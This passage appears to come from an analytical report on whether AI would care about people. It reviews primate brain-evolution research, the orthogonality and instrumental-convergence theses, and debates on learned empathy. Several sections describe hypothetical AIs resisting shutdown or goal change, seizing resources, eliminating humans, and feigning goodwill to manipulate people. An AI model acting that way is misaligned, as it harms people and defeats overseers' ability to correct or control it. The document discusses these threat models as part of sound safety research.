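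Tomasello's wider view is the best-developed form of the cooperative reading. He thinks great apes understand a good deal about what others see and want, and use that understanding mostly to compete. Humans also form shared goals. Two people carrying a table know that they are doing it together, and each adjusts to the other. Moll and Tomasello (2007) argue that children who regularly take part in such activities develop more powerful ways of thinking than they otherwise could. Tomasello traces this to ancestors who had to collaborate to get food. Someone who needed a partner to eat had a stake in that partner's welfare, and a reason to be a good partner, since nobody would forage with a bad one.

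An experiment by Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and colleagues in 2011 illustrates the connection. Pairs of three-year-olds pulled together on ropes to bring rewards within reach, and the apparatus then gave one child more than the other. The child with more was much more likely to even out the rewards after they had pulled together than when each child had worked alone or the rewards had already been there. Working together made no such difference to chimpanzees. This suggests that joint effort prompts young children to share. They presumably understood each other just as well in the conditions where they shared less.

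### The dispute over brain size

The most direct challenge to the social explanation came from Alex DeCasien, who had at first accepted it. DeCasien learned the theory as an undergraduate, returned to it as a doctoral student, and found that its supporters contradicted each other. One study had found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and another had found them in species where several males and several females live and mate together. DeCasien recounts in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* (2017) that researchers had presented both results as evidence for the social theory.

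DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, tested the explanations against each other on over 140 species. Diet explained differences in brain size, but neither group size nor mating system did once they accounted for body size, diet and ancestry. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters (KPBS, 2017). Fruit ripens in scattered places at different times and often has a tough skin to remove, so finding and eating it may take more thought. It also supplies more energy than leaves, and brains use a lot of energy.

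Dunbar accepts that fruit matters, but he thinks it made larger brains possible, while social life was the reason they evolved. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026), he reanalysed 31 pairs of related primate species. He argued that some primates responded to predators by living in larger groups, which required larger brains, and that they could support those brains only by eating more fruit. He says that two studies that found no link between brain size and group size had tested what limits brain growth, though they meant to test what drives it. The disagreement has therefore narrowed to which of several linked changes caused the others, which is hard to determine by comparing living species.

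Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner built a model to investigate what caused human brain size to evolve. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. She uses her brain to learn skills that bring in more energy. She may face nature alone, face it with a partner, compete against another individual, or join a partner in competing against another pair. The model uses real measurements of how much energy brain tissue needs. They then searched for the mixture of challenges that would produce adults with human-sized brains and bodies.

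The best mixture of challenges was 60% facing nature alone, 30% facing it with a partner, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. Cooperation made brains smaller, because an animal that can rely on its partner's skills has less reason to put energy into its own. Competition between individuals, the core of the Machiavellian reading, could enlarge brains, but it left bodies too small to be human. When such competition was common enough, food became so hard to win that the animals stopped putting energy into growth and reproduced early instead.

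These results count against both readings, but they depend on what the model leaves out. In the model, skills serve only to obtain energy, so winning a mate or an ally has no benefit unless it brings in food. González-Forero and Gardner call their analysis an illustrative starting point. They also suggest that the cooperation in the best mixture could have made human thinking more cooperative, even though it did not enlarge the brain.

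Social life also enters the model through culture. Human-sized brains evolved only when individuals kept benefiting from further learning as their skill increased. González-Forero and Gardner think culture could have made this possible, because a young person surrounded by knowledgeable elders always has more to learn. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) discusses a later version in which selection directly favours fertility, and large brains evolve only as a by-product. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) found that this happens when individuals face a hard environment and, apparently, when they have cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that builds up from one generation to the next.

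Octopuses are a broader difficulty for the theory, because they are clever but mostly live alone. They solve problems, use tools and sometimes play, and many die after breeding once, so parents teach their young nothing. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Species that live on or near the seafloor, where there is more to eat and more to learn about, had larger brains than open-water species. The effect was about two-thirds as strong as that of body size. Species that live in groups did not have larger brains, and the estimated effect of group living was slightly negative.

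The evidence from other animals is mixed. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) supports the social theory with comparisons among wild fish within species. But Basava and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that solitary reptiles have larger brains for their size than social ones, and that among African mole-rats the solitary species have the larger brains. They also cite a meta-analysis that found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition overall, though mostly from studies of mammals and birds.

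Basava and colleagues had registered their predictions in advance, using a mathematical model in which brains grow when knowledge brings in enough calories to feed them. Animals in the model can learn alone or from others. Both ways of learning can produce large brains, but runaway growth of brains and culture like that of humans occurs only under a narrow set of conditions, with extreme reliance on learning from others.

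Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it means that intelligence requires a social life, or that people are intelligent mainly because their ancestors had to manage one another. There is better support for the narrower claim that human intelligence depends on learning from other people, both from Herrmann and colleagues' results and from the models of researchers who doubt the social explanation of brain size. But this claim gives less support to premise 3, because a creature can learn a great deal from others without caring about them.

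### From human evolution to AI

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, applies a social theory of intelligence to AI in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He defines intelligence roughly as the ability to predict and influence one's own future. When a creature lives among other intelligent creatures, much of its future depends on what they do, which depends on what they predict it will do. Each improvement in one mind makes the others harder to predict, as in Humphrey's ratchet. He thinks this drove the growth of human intelligence.

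He adds that intelligence grows by joining things together. Mitochondria, which supply animal and plant cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. His team found a similar process in a simulation. It ran thousands of short strings of random bytes in pairs, as programs that could overwrite each other, and after millions of these interactions, programs that copied themselves often appeared. He argues that simple copiers combined into more complex ones. Human societies are another case, since specialists together can make a computer from raw materials, which no single person knows how to do. He thinks such a society is already a superhuman intelligence and that language models, which learn from its writings, are a new part of it. He considers it a mistake to picture them as a rival species.

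His account of human knowledge as collective fits well with the research on culture, but it is a weaker guide to how AI would treat people. Mitochondria stayed because their hosts came to need them, but they lost most of their genes and the ability to live on their own. People could likewise survive as part of a larger whole and lose their freedom. The argument also doesn't settle whether the collective has to include people, since a large society of AIs that modelled one another and divided up their work would meet his description of intelligence just as well without them.

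How much human evolution can tell us about AI depends on how similar the conditions are. Some are fairly similar:

- Language models learn from knowledge that other people have accumulated, as children do, though they do it mainly by reading. This holds for much of their training but is no requirement of high ability. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from, and beat the strongest chess program of the time.
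- An AI that works with people has to predict them, and they react to what it does. Developers can also train AIs among other agents, which would bring back some of the pressures Humphrey described.
- Developers select. They reward some behaviour, discard models that behave badly and build on the ones they keep. This is closer to breeding sheepdogs than to natural selection in a wild troop, and it works only while the breeders stay in charge. It also favours whatever people approve of, which an AI might supply out of concern or out of skill at pleasing them.

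Others are quite different:

- Early humans were roughly equal. Nobody was so much stronger or cleverer that the rest could not resist, and everybody had to sleep. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm has argued that hunter-gatherers stay fairly equal because the others in a camp will join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them. By definition, a superintelligence would not be people's equal in this way, although other AIs might be its equals.
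- Tomasello's foragers needed one another to eat, and went on needing one another all their lives. AI systems now depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. That dependence could end as machines take over the work, whereas no early human could look forward to a time when other humans would be unnecessary.
- The feelings that kinship and reciprocity favoured took many generations to evolve, in creatures whose own offspring gained or lost by them. Nothing in the training of a language model corresponds to having descendants who benefit from its friendships.
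- Humans share a kind of body, with the same sorts of pain and hunger, and a long childhood. Human brains grow at the expense of the body, which, as McElreath (2018) notes in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, keeps people small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer than other apes. Every adult has survived years in which somebody stronger looked after them. A language model has read millions of accounts of childhood but has never been a child.

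The human case is better evidence for premise 2 than for premise 3, because the similarities are mostly about how an AI would come to understand people, and the differences are mostly about why understanding people went together with treating them well.

Humphrey's theory also gives a reason to distrust our intuitions about whether an AI cares about people. If human thought evolved for dealing with sympathetic partners, he reasoned, people will tend to assume such a partner where none exists. They bargain with the weather through prayer and sacrifice, and a gambler who has repeatedly lost on red keeps betting on it, as if the roulette wheel would eventually give in. The gambler's losses expose his mistake. A similar mistake is harder to notice with a chatbot, because a chatbot does respond to persuasion, in language it learned from people, whether or not it has any sympathy for the person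 it is talking to.

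## From 2001: the case that a powerful AI would be indifferent to people

In 1997 Eliezer Yudkowsky was a teenager who wanted a superintelligence built as soon as possible, and he expected it to be moral. He reasoned, as he later described in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, that if life has a meaning, humans seem unable to work out what it is, so a superintelligence should look for it. If life has no meaning, he thought, building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else. He also assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. He came to see this as a mistake, and much of the case for indifference consists of reasons to reject that assumption.

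The AIs that frightened film audiences at the time, in *Terminator* and *The Matrix*, were enemies of humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a plan for a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky argued that such stories give machines human instincts. If you punch a man in the nose, his blood races and his hands form fists before he has thought about it. A young AI might only notice that a fist had hit its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. To arrive at retaliation by reasoning, it would have to work out that the human meant to do damage, that the AI as a whole was the target, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Humans evolved to retaliate without this reasoning, but a program has no such instinct unless something in its development puts one there.

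He thought the same was true of selfishness. An AI that didn't put itself first would be a mind that "just cares about other things", with no selfish urge to suppress. This made him hopeful that a friendly AI would have no selfish nature that could lead it to rebel. But kindness doesn't appear by itself either. He imagined an AI that controls a city's traffic and regards congestion as bad in itself. It might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, without ever judging that traffic matters more than lives, because the idea that running people over is bad had never occurred to it.

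Yudkowsky also discussed an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and turns the whole Solar System into computers to do it. In 2001 this example did not worry him much. Everyone who hears it can see that the AI behaved terribly, and he thought it might be possible to build an AI that fully understood the judgement behind that reaction.

His best-known statement of the danger came in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). The AI neither hates you nor loves you, he wrote, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In a review of Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared this with what humans did to woolly mammoths and moas, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand. People wiped out the moas because they wanted meat, not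 because they hated them.

### The paperclip example and the orthogonality thesis

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field's most famous illustration. He said it seemed perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can. If a well-meaning team made a big enough mistake in designing its goals, the AI might turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom deliberately chose a silly goal that no wise person would have, so that readers would stop expecting the AI to be wise in the human sense.

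Bostrom stated the general claim formally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which doesn't include wisdom or good judgement about what to want. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and the thesis treats intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point stands for a possible mind. He says "almost" because a few combinations wouldn't work. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal in memory, and a highly intelligent system that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

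The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not imply that a real superintelligence would probably be indifferent to people. It is equally compatible with one that loves them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for defending this modest claim and then relying on the much stronger one that hostile AI is likely, which makes the danger look greater than they have shown it to be.

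Bostrom did have a separate reason for the stronger claim. He thought it would be easier to build an AI that wants to count grains of sand than one with anything like human values, because human values are so complicated. That was a reasonable view of an AI whose programmers write its goal in code. It fits less well with a language model, which learns from human writing and which developers then train to behave well without writing down a goal for it to maximise. Bostrom himself noted that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit the human's motives. A language model isn't copied from a brain, but its training exposes it to human values far more than a sand-counting AI's would, though it may or may not come to hold those values.

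Even some people who doubt that AI is very dangerous accept the modest claim. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the argument he rejected, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

### How a harmless goal leads to a demand for resources

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi would probably be dangerous, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. Bostrom made a similar argument, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis. He wrote that certain intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

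The pi-calculating AI has a reason to stay on even though it doesn't fear death, because it will calculate fewer digits if someone switches it off. It also has a reason to stop anyone changing its goal, because a future version of it that preferred poetry would neglect pi. Better algorithms and faster computers would produce more digits. Computers need materials and energy, and no supply of them is ever enough, since pi has infinitely many digits. Even if the AI doesn't dislike people, it has a reason to get rid of them, because they use land, metal and electricity that could go into computers, and they might try to turn it off.

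A limited goal looks safer, but Bostrom points out that it may not be. Suppose an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It scores 1 if 32 good paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. It thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it has made a mistake, and each new check halves that chance. After $n$ checks, one more would raise its expected score by

$$\frac{0.001}{2^{n}}-\frac{0.001}{2^{n+1}}=\frac{0.0005}{2^{n}}$$

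This number shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. If checking uses up nothing the AI cares about, and it has nothing better to do, it will go on checking forever and can always use more equipment to do it. If each check took a millionth of a point off its score, it would stop after nine checks. So a designer could make this AI stop by making it value something besides the paperclips. It would not count harm to people against checking unless somebody had made it do so.

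According to the orthogonality thesis, even a highly intelligent AI could give people no moral weight. The instrumental convergence thesis is about what such an AI would then do, and it doesn't imply that people would be irrelevant to its plans. They would matter as a source of materials or an obstacle, much as a fox matters to a farmer, and an AI that people can still switch off has to take them into account.

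An indifferent AI could also behave well for a long time. Bostrom accepts that somebody might arrange things so that helping people was the best way to calculate pi. But if the AI later became able to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. The repeated game had the same difficulty when one party no longer needed the other.

The argument has limits. Omohundro described his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers may be able to prevent them. Bostrom preferred not to call them drives, because the word suggests an urge. Most people see good reason to file their tax returns, but they don't usually have a drive to do it. He also thought that a superintelligence would most clearly want unlimited resources if it had no serious rivals. One that might meet others as powerful as itself would face strategic questions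 that he thought nobody yet understood well.

### Could reasoning alone make an AI moral?

According to the social-cognition argument, an AI's dealings with other minds could give rise to goodwill, through either empathic simulation or reasons to cooperate. Many philosophers have hoped, more ambitiously, that a sufficiently intelligent being would become good just by thinking clearly. If they were right, the orthogonality thesis would be false or at least irrelevant.

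One version starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that an AI good at reasoning in general would also be good at moral reasoning, and would realise that suffering is bad. An AI that understood everything except morality would, the essay argues, be as odd as one that reasoned well about everything except black holes. It cites humans as a precedent, because evolution selected us for reproduction but did so by giving us general reasoning, which we used to discover moral truths.

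The human precedent is weaker than it looks, because people who reasoned their way to new moral views already had sympathy and guilt. Trivers and others think these feelings evolved because they were useful in dealing with other people. Reasoning can lead someone who already cares about her neighbours to care about strangers, but it is much less clear that it could lead a mind that cared about nobody to start caring.

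An AI might also know that people consider cruelty wrong, or even that cruelty *is* wrong, without being moved to avoid it. Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone without some desire, and if he was right, moral knowledge alone would never move an AI to act. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs can motivate people by themselves. An AI could have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, be extremely intelligent without ever arriving at them, or have a mind so alien that it contained nothing much like beliefs and desires.

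Kantians think reason can guide action without a prior desire. The essay on Oxford University Press's blog contrasts Hume's view with the Kantian view that some things are worth wanting, so the desires of rational beings would eventually converge as they learned more. Christine Korsgaard has given perhaps the best modern defence of the related idea that anyone who tries to act on consistent principles is committed to morality. Allan Gibbard replied that it seems possible for a tyrant like Caligula to want to cause as much suffering as he can and still be consistent. The blog essay warns that even if the Kantians are right, nobody knows whether the values shared by all rational beings would be good for humans.

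In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky answers his younger self by imagining a "ghost of perfect emptiness", a mind with no values at all that sets out to discover morality. It can't begin, because to decide to think about the question, it must already believe that thinking is more likely than a Ouija board to give it the answer, and it must have some idea of what would count as an answer. A defender of moral realism can reply that no real AI would be so empty, and that any mind able to do science has standards for judging evidence. That is true, and a mind can use those standards to decide what to believe about suffering, but the disagreement is over whether they also give it a reason to prevent suffering.

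Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a slightly narrower version of the orthogonality thesis by describing minds that would satisfy it. It starts with AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent that would need impossible amounts of computing power. AIXI works out the best way to obtain whatever reward you define for it, and nothing in the design favours kind rewards over cruel ones. Armstrong then argues that people who could build human-level AI could build it with a very wide range of goals. This is strong evidence that indifferent superintelligences are possible, but it can't show how often a particular training method would produce one.

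### Petersen's route from learning to ethics

The most detailed attempt to derive ethics from intelligence takes Bostrom's own views as its premises. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen begins by asking what a paperclip is. Do staples count? Does a clip count if it is only 20 nanometres long and can't hold paper? Does an ordinary-looking clip count if all the paper and all the people have already become paperclips? Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so an AI with a goal like making paperclips would have to learn what its goal is.

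This raises a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. You can only learn something by checking it against a standard. If an AI revises its final goal because the goal falls short of some other standard, then that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that an agent can look for coherence by trying to make its beliefs and aims fit together. When Scrooge comes to value good company over money, he seems to have found a better goal, not just a better way of getting what he always wanted.

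Petersen thinks that the search for coherence leads an agent to look beyond its present self, first to its future selves. His example is Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit and developed and named by Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about any pain she will feel on a future Tuesday, so she books painful surgery for Tuesdays and skips the anaesthetic to save money. But she knows that when Tuesday comes, she will care as much as anyone would and try to cancel. To keep the appointment, she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom had used Parfit's original example to show that someone can have irrational goals and still plan well. Petersen answers that Hortense can't plan well, because her present and future selves work against each other.

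A program can copy itself, merge with others or hand its work to a successor, so an AI that cares about its future selves has no obvious limit on what counts as one. Petersen thinks it would also look back to the goals its designers were pursuing when they built it, and treat them as part of the same project. It would then see that people want paperclips to hold paper, and it would make useful ones. Since the designers' goals are connected to everyone else's, the AI would try to reconcile the goals of all creatures, which Petersen says is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

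The backward step is the hardest to accept. An agent can understand why something made it without adopting the maker's purpose. People know that evolution shaped their desires because those desires led to more offspring, and they use contraception anyway. A son who learns that his parents had him to get cheap labour on the farm needn't let that affect what he does with his life. Petersen's argument requires the AI to treat its designers' intentions as a guide to what its own goal means. An AI might do that if its makers had trained it to, but coherence alone doesn't seem to require it.

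Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He thought each of his claims was plausible but noted that they were less plausible together. If an argument has six independent steps and each is 82% likely, the chance that all six are right is about 30%. He also made an exception for an AI with a goal so simple and precise that it has nothing to learn, such as making clips of one exact alloy, shape and size. He wrote that "we would still be in serious trouble" if such a goal could drive a superintelligence.

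### Would an AI keep the goals it started with?

Petersen's argument depends on AIs revising their goals, but the usual view is that they would try not to. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), by Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues, illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Bostrom had applied the same reasoning to a friendly AI in 2003, arguing that someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. A superintelligence that really cared about people would therefore try to go on caring. If that is right, premise 4 of the social-cognition argument is more secure than it may seem, but only for an AI that cares about people before it becomes powerful.

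In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig disputes the usual view that a general AI would keep its final goal. He argues that this view rests on questionable assumptions about what goals are, and that the AI may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. People do this when they lose their religion. Someone who has spent twenty years trying to save souls and then stops believing in souls can't carry on with the same goal, and the old goal doesn't determine exactly what should replace it. An AI that starts with a crude picture of the world could face the same problem many times.

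This weakens the prediction that a paperclip maximiser would remain one, but it gives no particular reason to expect that the new goal would include people. An AI that began by caring about people might also stop. Bostrom, too, allowed that an agent might change its final goals in some cases. For example, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify that it had done so, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. This could help people, provided that they had something to offer the AI and some way of checking that its goal had changed.

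In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control requires general intelligence, which lets an agent step back from its task and consider the wider situation. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. An AI that can step back from making paperclips to consider that people might switch it off could also ask whether paperclips are worth making. If so, the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

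Müller and Cannon are right that a mind clever enough to outwit humanity could probably think about its own goals, but it could do so without changing them. A tobacco executive may be able to lecture very well on the ethics of selling cigarettes and still go on selling them. For the orthogonality thesis to fail, reflection would have to push minds towards *particular* goals, and Müller and Cannon's distinction doesn't show that it would. To be dangerous, an AI needs skill in planning, science, persuasion and so on across many fields, and all of those fall under Bostrom's definition. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

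### The case restated in 2025

By the time Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, companies were training AIs whose goals nobody had written. The book therefore focuses less on programmers' mistakes and more on what training produces. Developers adjust a network until its outputs score well, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this may leave it with drives that merely happened to go with good scores. They compare this with the human taste for sweetness. Sweet food gave our ancestors energy, but people later made sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost none. An AI trained to please its users might likewise end up wanting something as different from a pleased user as sucralose is from sugar.

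Some people in the industry don't think it would be a tragedy if AI replaced us. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans.

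Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about other kinds of mind too, including minds that run on chips and have nothing in common with ours. But they think that valuing different kinds of mind is itself a particular value that most possible minds don't have. A superintelligence without it would probably use up the resources that other civilisations, human or alien, needed to exist. So someone who hands over the future out of respect for strange new minds may ensure that very few of them ever exist. In a parable by Soares, the AI burns every human and alien child for fuel and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows. The puppets never make the same speech twice, but nobody is watching, because the AI never had feelings and has long since taken itself apart.

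Even if most possible minds would be indifferent to people, a trained AI need not be, because training doesn't pick minds at random. Much of the human writing that language models learn from praises kindness to strangers, and post-training then favours the character of a helpful assistant. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that an AI may resemble such a character only in the situations it was trained for, just as people's taste for sweetness led them to high-energy food only until they could make sweeteners. The disagreement depends on how well trained behaviour carries over when an AI becomes far more capable and gets options that no one could give it in training.

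Several reviewers thought the book had not shown that it would carry over badly. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2025 that developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead, test a model in many settings and correct the problems they find. He also thought the book moved too quickly from the claim that an AI's values would be imperfect to the claim that they would be catastrophic. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the book's case depends on AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful in a sudden leap, and that the book did little to defend this assumption. If progress were gradual, she argued, people could learn from weaker systems first.

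*AI Ethics: If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die?*, a review by the University of Texas project Ethics Unwrapped, found many of the book's points plausible on their face but noted how often they rest on fairy tales, parables and science fiction. It grants that this is partly unavoidable because nobody has built a superintelligence. A parable such as the 2003 paperclip example can show how an indifferent AI might come about, but not how likely that is.

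## From 2009: whether understanding other minds brings concern for them

The case for indifference assumes that an AI could understand people very well without caring about them. According to the stronger form of premise 3 in the social-cognition argument, understanding people tends to bring concern for them.

Yudkowsky argued in 2009, in *Sympathetic Minds*, that concern for other people is separate from the ability to predict them, and that evolution happened to add it. He says a brain is too complicated for anyone to work out its behaviour from the outside, the way people worked out gravity, but a person can put their own brain into roughly the same state as someone else's and see what it does. He calls this "empathy"; this report calls it empathic simulation. He uses "sympathy" for smiling when someone else smiles and hurting when they hurt. Simulation only gives you a prediction, whereas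 sympathy makes how the other person is doing rewarding or punishing for you.

He thinks evolution could add sympathy easily because the machinery for mirroring other minds was already there. A mother who winces when her child winces will feed him, warm him and pull thorns out of his foot without needing a separate instinct for each. Allies who share each other's feelings likewise build up favours without needing a separate instinct for each kind of help. Evolution might instead have given people an abstract desire for their relatives to get what they want, but that would have required a built-in definition of wanting.

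A human brain can't rewire itself quickly, so it uses the same tissue for its own feelings and for guessing at other people's. An AI wouldn't have to predict people this way. It could run a separate model of a person, built on different methods from its own mind, and keep the results from affecting its motives. To imagine how such an AI would see you, Yudkowsky suggests thinking of yourself as a machine with levers. Some levers release coins and others make the machine fire a bullet, so the operator learns which to pull and in what order. A paperclip maximiser that still needed human help would learn which levers produce goodwill, and might display a smile to get it.

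This shows that an agent can predict others well without caring about them. But Yudkowsky was describing an expected utility maximiser, an agent that already has an exact way to score any future and picks the action with the best expected score. An agent that has to learn what is good for it could make mistakes, including mistaking someone else's good for its own.

### Concern as a learning error

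Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, built an argument on such mistakes in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). Suppose an animal has an entirely selfish reward function, which only rewards food and warmth and punishes injury. These signals are few and simple, but the animal's world model can be in a vast number of states, and the animal can't try them all to find out which are pleasant. It therefore relies on a learned reward model, even for situations it imagines when planning.

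The world model also has to be efficient. "I have burned my hand" and "she has burned her hand" share many features, such as the flame, the flinch and the blister the next day. Millidge reckons that a world model with separate concepts for the self and for others would need at least twice as much storage and data. An efficient one uses mostly the same concepts for both, so the two events produce similar patterns of activity. The reward model has already learned that the first pattern is bad. It has to generalise to new inputs, so it estimates that the second is bad too. The animal now finds someone else's burn unpleasant, although its reward function responds only to its own.

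Millidge doesn't think theory of mind produces concern for others by itself. He expects any world model with enough data to develop theory of mind, because it is useful for prediction, and he agrees that an ideal utility maximiser such as AIXI could simulate your mind perfectly and feel nothing when you suffered. His claim covers agents that learn a reward model from experience. Mammals and birds do this, and he thinks advanced AIs may too.

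The theory predicts that concern will fade gradually as others become less like oneself. Millidge cites evidence that people empathise more with members of their own group and with species more closely related to humans. The theory also suggests that concern may grow with scale, because larger models form better concepts and generalise further. A superintelligence would then be more likely to care about people than a weaker AI. But Millidge adds that larger reward models may also draw finer distinctions, which would have the opposite effect.

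He is unsure how similar to us an AI would find itself. It would learn from human writing and work in settings that people had built, so its concepts of human experience might be close to its concepts of its own experience. On the other hand, it might run across a string of data centres, and it could copy itself, which people can't do.

The rewards an AI generalises from also matter. An animal's reward model starts with pain and hunger, which other animals share. A language model's rewards come from things like correct proofs and answers that people prefer. If the model generalised those rewards to other people, it might value somebody else's correct proof, which is very different from caring whether she is in pain. A commenter on Millidge's essay raised a similar worry, that people and AIs may lack a "common currency" of experience.

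Another commenter noted that modeling someone's desire may lead you to share it instead of caring about them. If you model a friend's love of chocolate with the machinery of your own desires, you may end up wanting chocolate yourself rather than wanting your friend to have it, which makes you rivals when only one bar is left.

### Tofu and feta

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's motivations might inform the design of safe AI, thinks the argument has an obvious flaw. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), he compares tofu with feta. Both are pale foods that you can pick up with a fork, so a child who loves tofu may look forward to her first cube of feta. Once she tastes it, she has separate feelings about feta, and if she dislikes it, she won't stay fond of it just because it resembles tofu.

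Byrnes says the same about eating tofu yourself and watching your friend Ahmed eat it. The two events have a lot in common, but only eating it yourself fills your stomach. A useful world model has to tell them apart, if only because you need to chew when you're the one eating. Whenever your reward model predicts pleasure from Ahmed's meal, you don't feel that pleasure, and learning corrects the prediction. Byrnes grants that a baby who likes hugs might enjoy seeing somebody else get one, but he doesn't expect the effect to last even five minutes.

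He accepts that people simulate one another by default but denies that this comes with goodwill, since someone can imagine herself in your place to capture and torture you more effectively.

A small calculation makes the disagreement precise. Describe each event with three numbers, which record whether something good happens, whether it happens to the agent, and whether it happens to someone else. The agent's own good fortune is then $(1,1,0)$ and another's is $(1,0,1)$. The reward model gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

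$$\hat r = w_{\text{event}}\,x_{\text{event}} + w_{\text{self}}\,x_{\text{self}} + w_{\text{other}}\,x_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose the agent has learned only that its own good fortune pays 1. Any weights with $w_{\text{event}} + w_{\text{self}} = 1$ fit this experience. Many learning methods favour small weights, and the set with the smallest sum of squares is

$$(w_{\text{event}}, w_{\text{self}}, w_{\text{other}}) = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0\right)$$

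With these weights, the agent estimates the value of someone else's good fortune as $\tfrac12 + 0 = \tfrac12$. As Millidge's argument predicts, it values others' good fortune half as much as its own, even though it has never gained anything from theirs.

Now let the agent watch other people's good fortune and receive nothing. The weights must also satisfy $w_{\text{event}} + w_{\text{other}} = 0$, and the smallest ones that fit both facts are

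$$\left(\tfrac13, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right)$$

The agent still values its own good fortune at $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 = 1$, but it values another's at $\tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0$. The weight on the event remains positive, so the agent still uses a shared concept of good fortune. When the good fortune is another's, the negative weight on "other" cancels the event's effect on motivation. This illustrates Byrnes's view that the overlap in meaning lasts but the overlap in motivation doesn't.

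A closer resemblance raises the agent's first estimate but doesn't stop it from falling later. If four features describe the event instead of one, and both cases share all four, each of the five weights on the agent's own case starts at $\tfrac15$ and another's good fortune is initially worth $\tfrac45$. Once the agent learns that another's good fortune brings it no reward, that value again falls to 0. Millidge could therefore be right about how world models store experiences and still be wrong about what adults, or well-trained AIs, end up caring about.

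### When the spillover might last

An agent that couldn't tell its own case from anyone else's would never correct the error. With only the first number to go on, and equal experience of both cases, it would value all good fortune at $\tfrac12$. But it also couldn't tell whether it had eaten. When Byrnes first raised his objection, in the comments on Millidge's essay, he considered whether the brain might hide just this distinction from its reward model, and thought that would be difficult.

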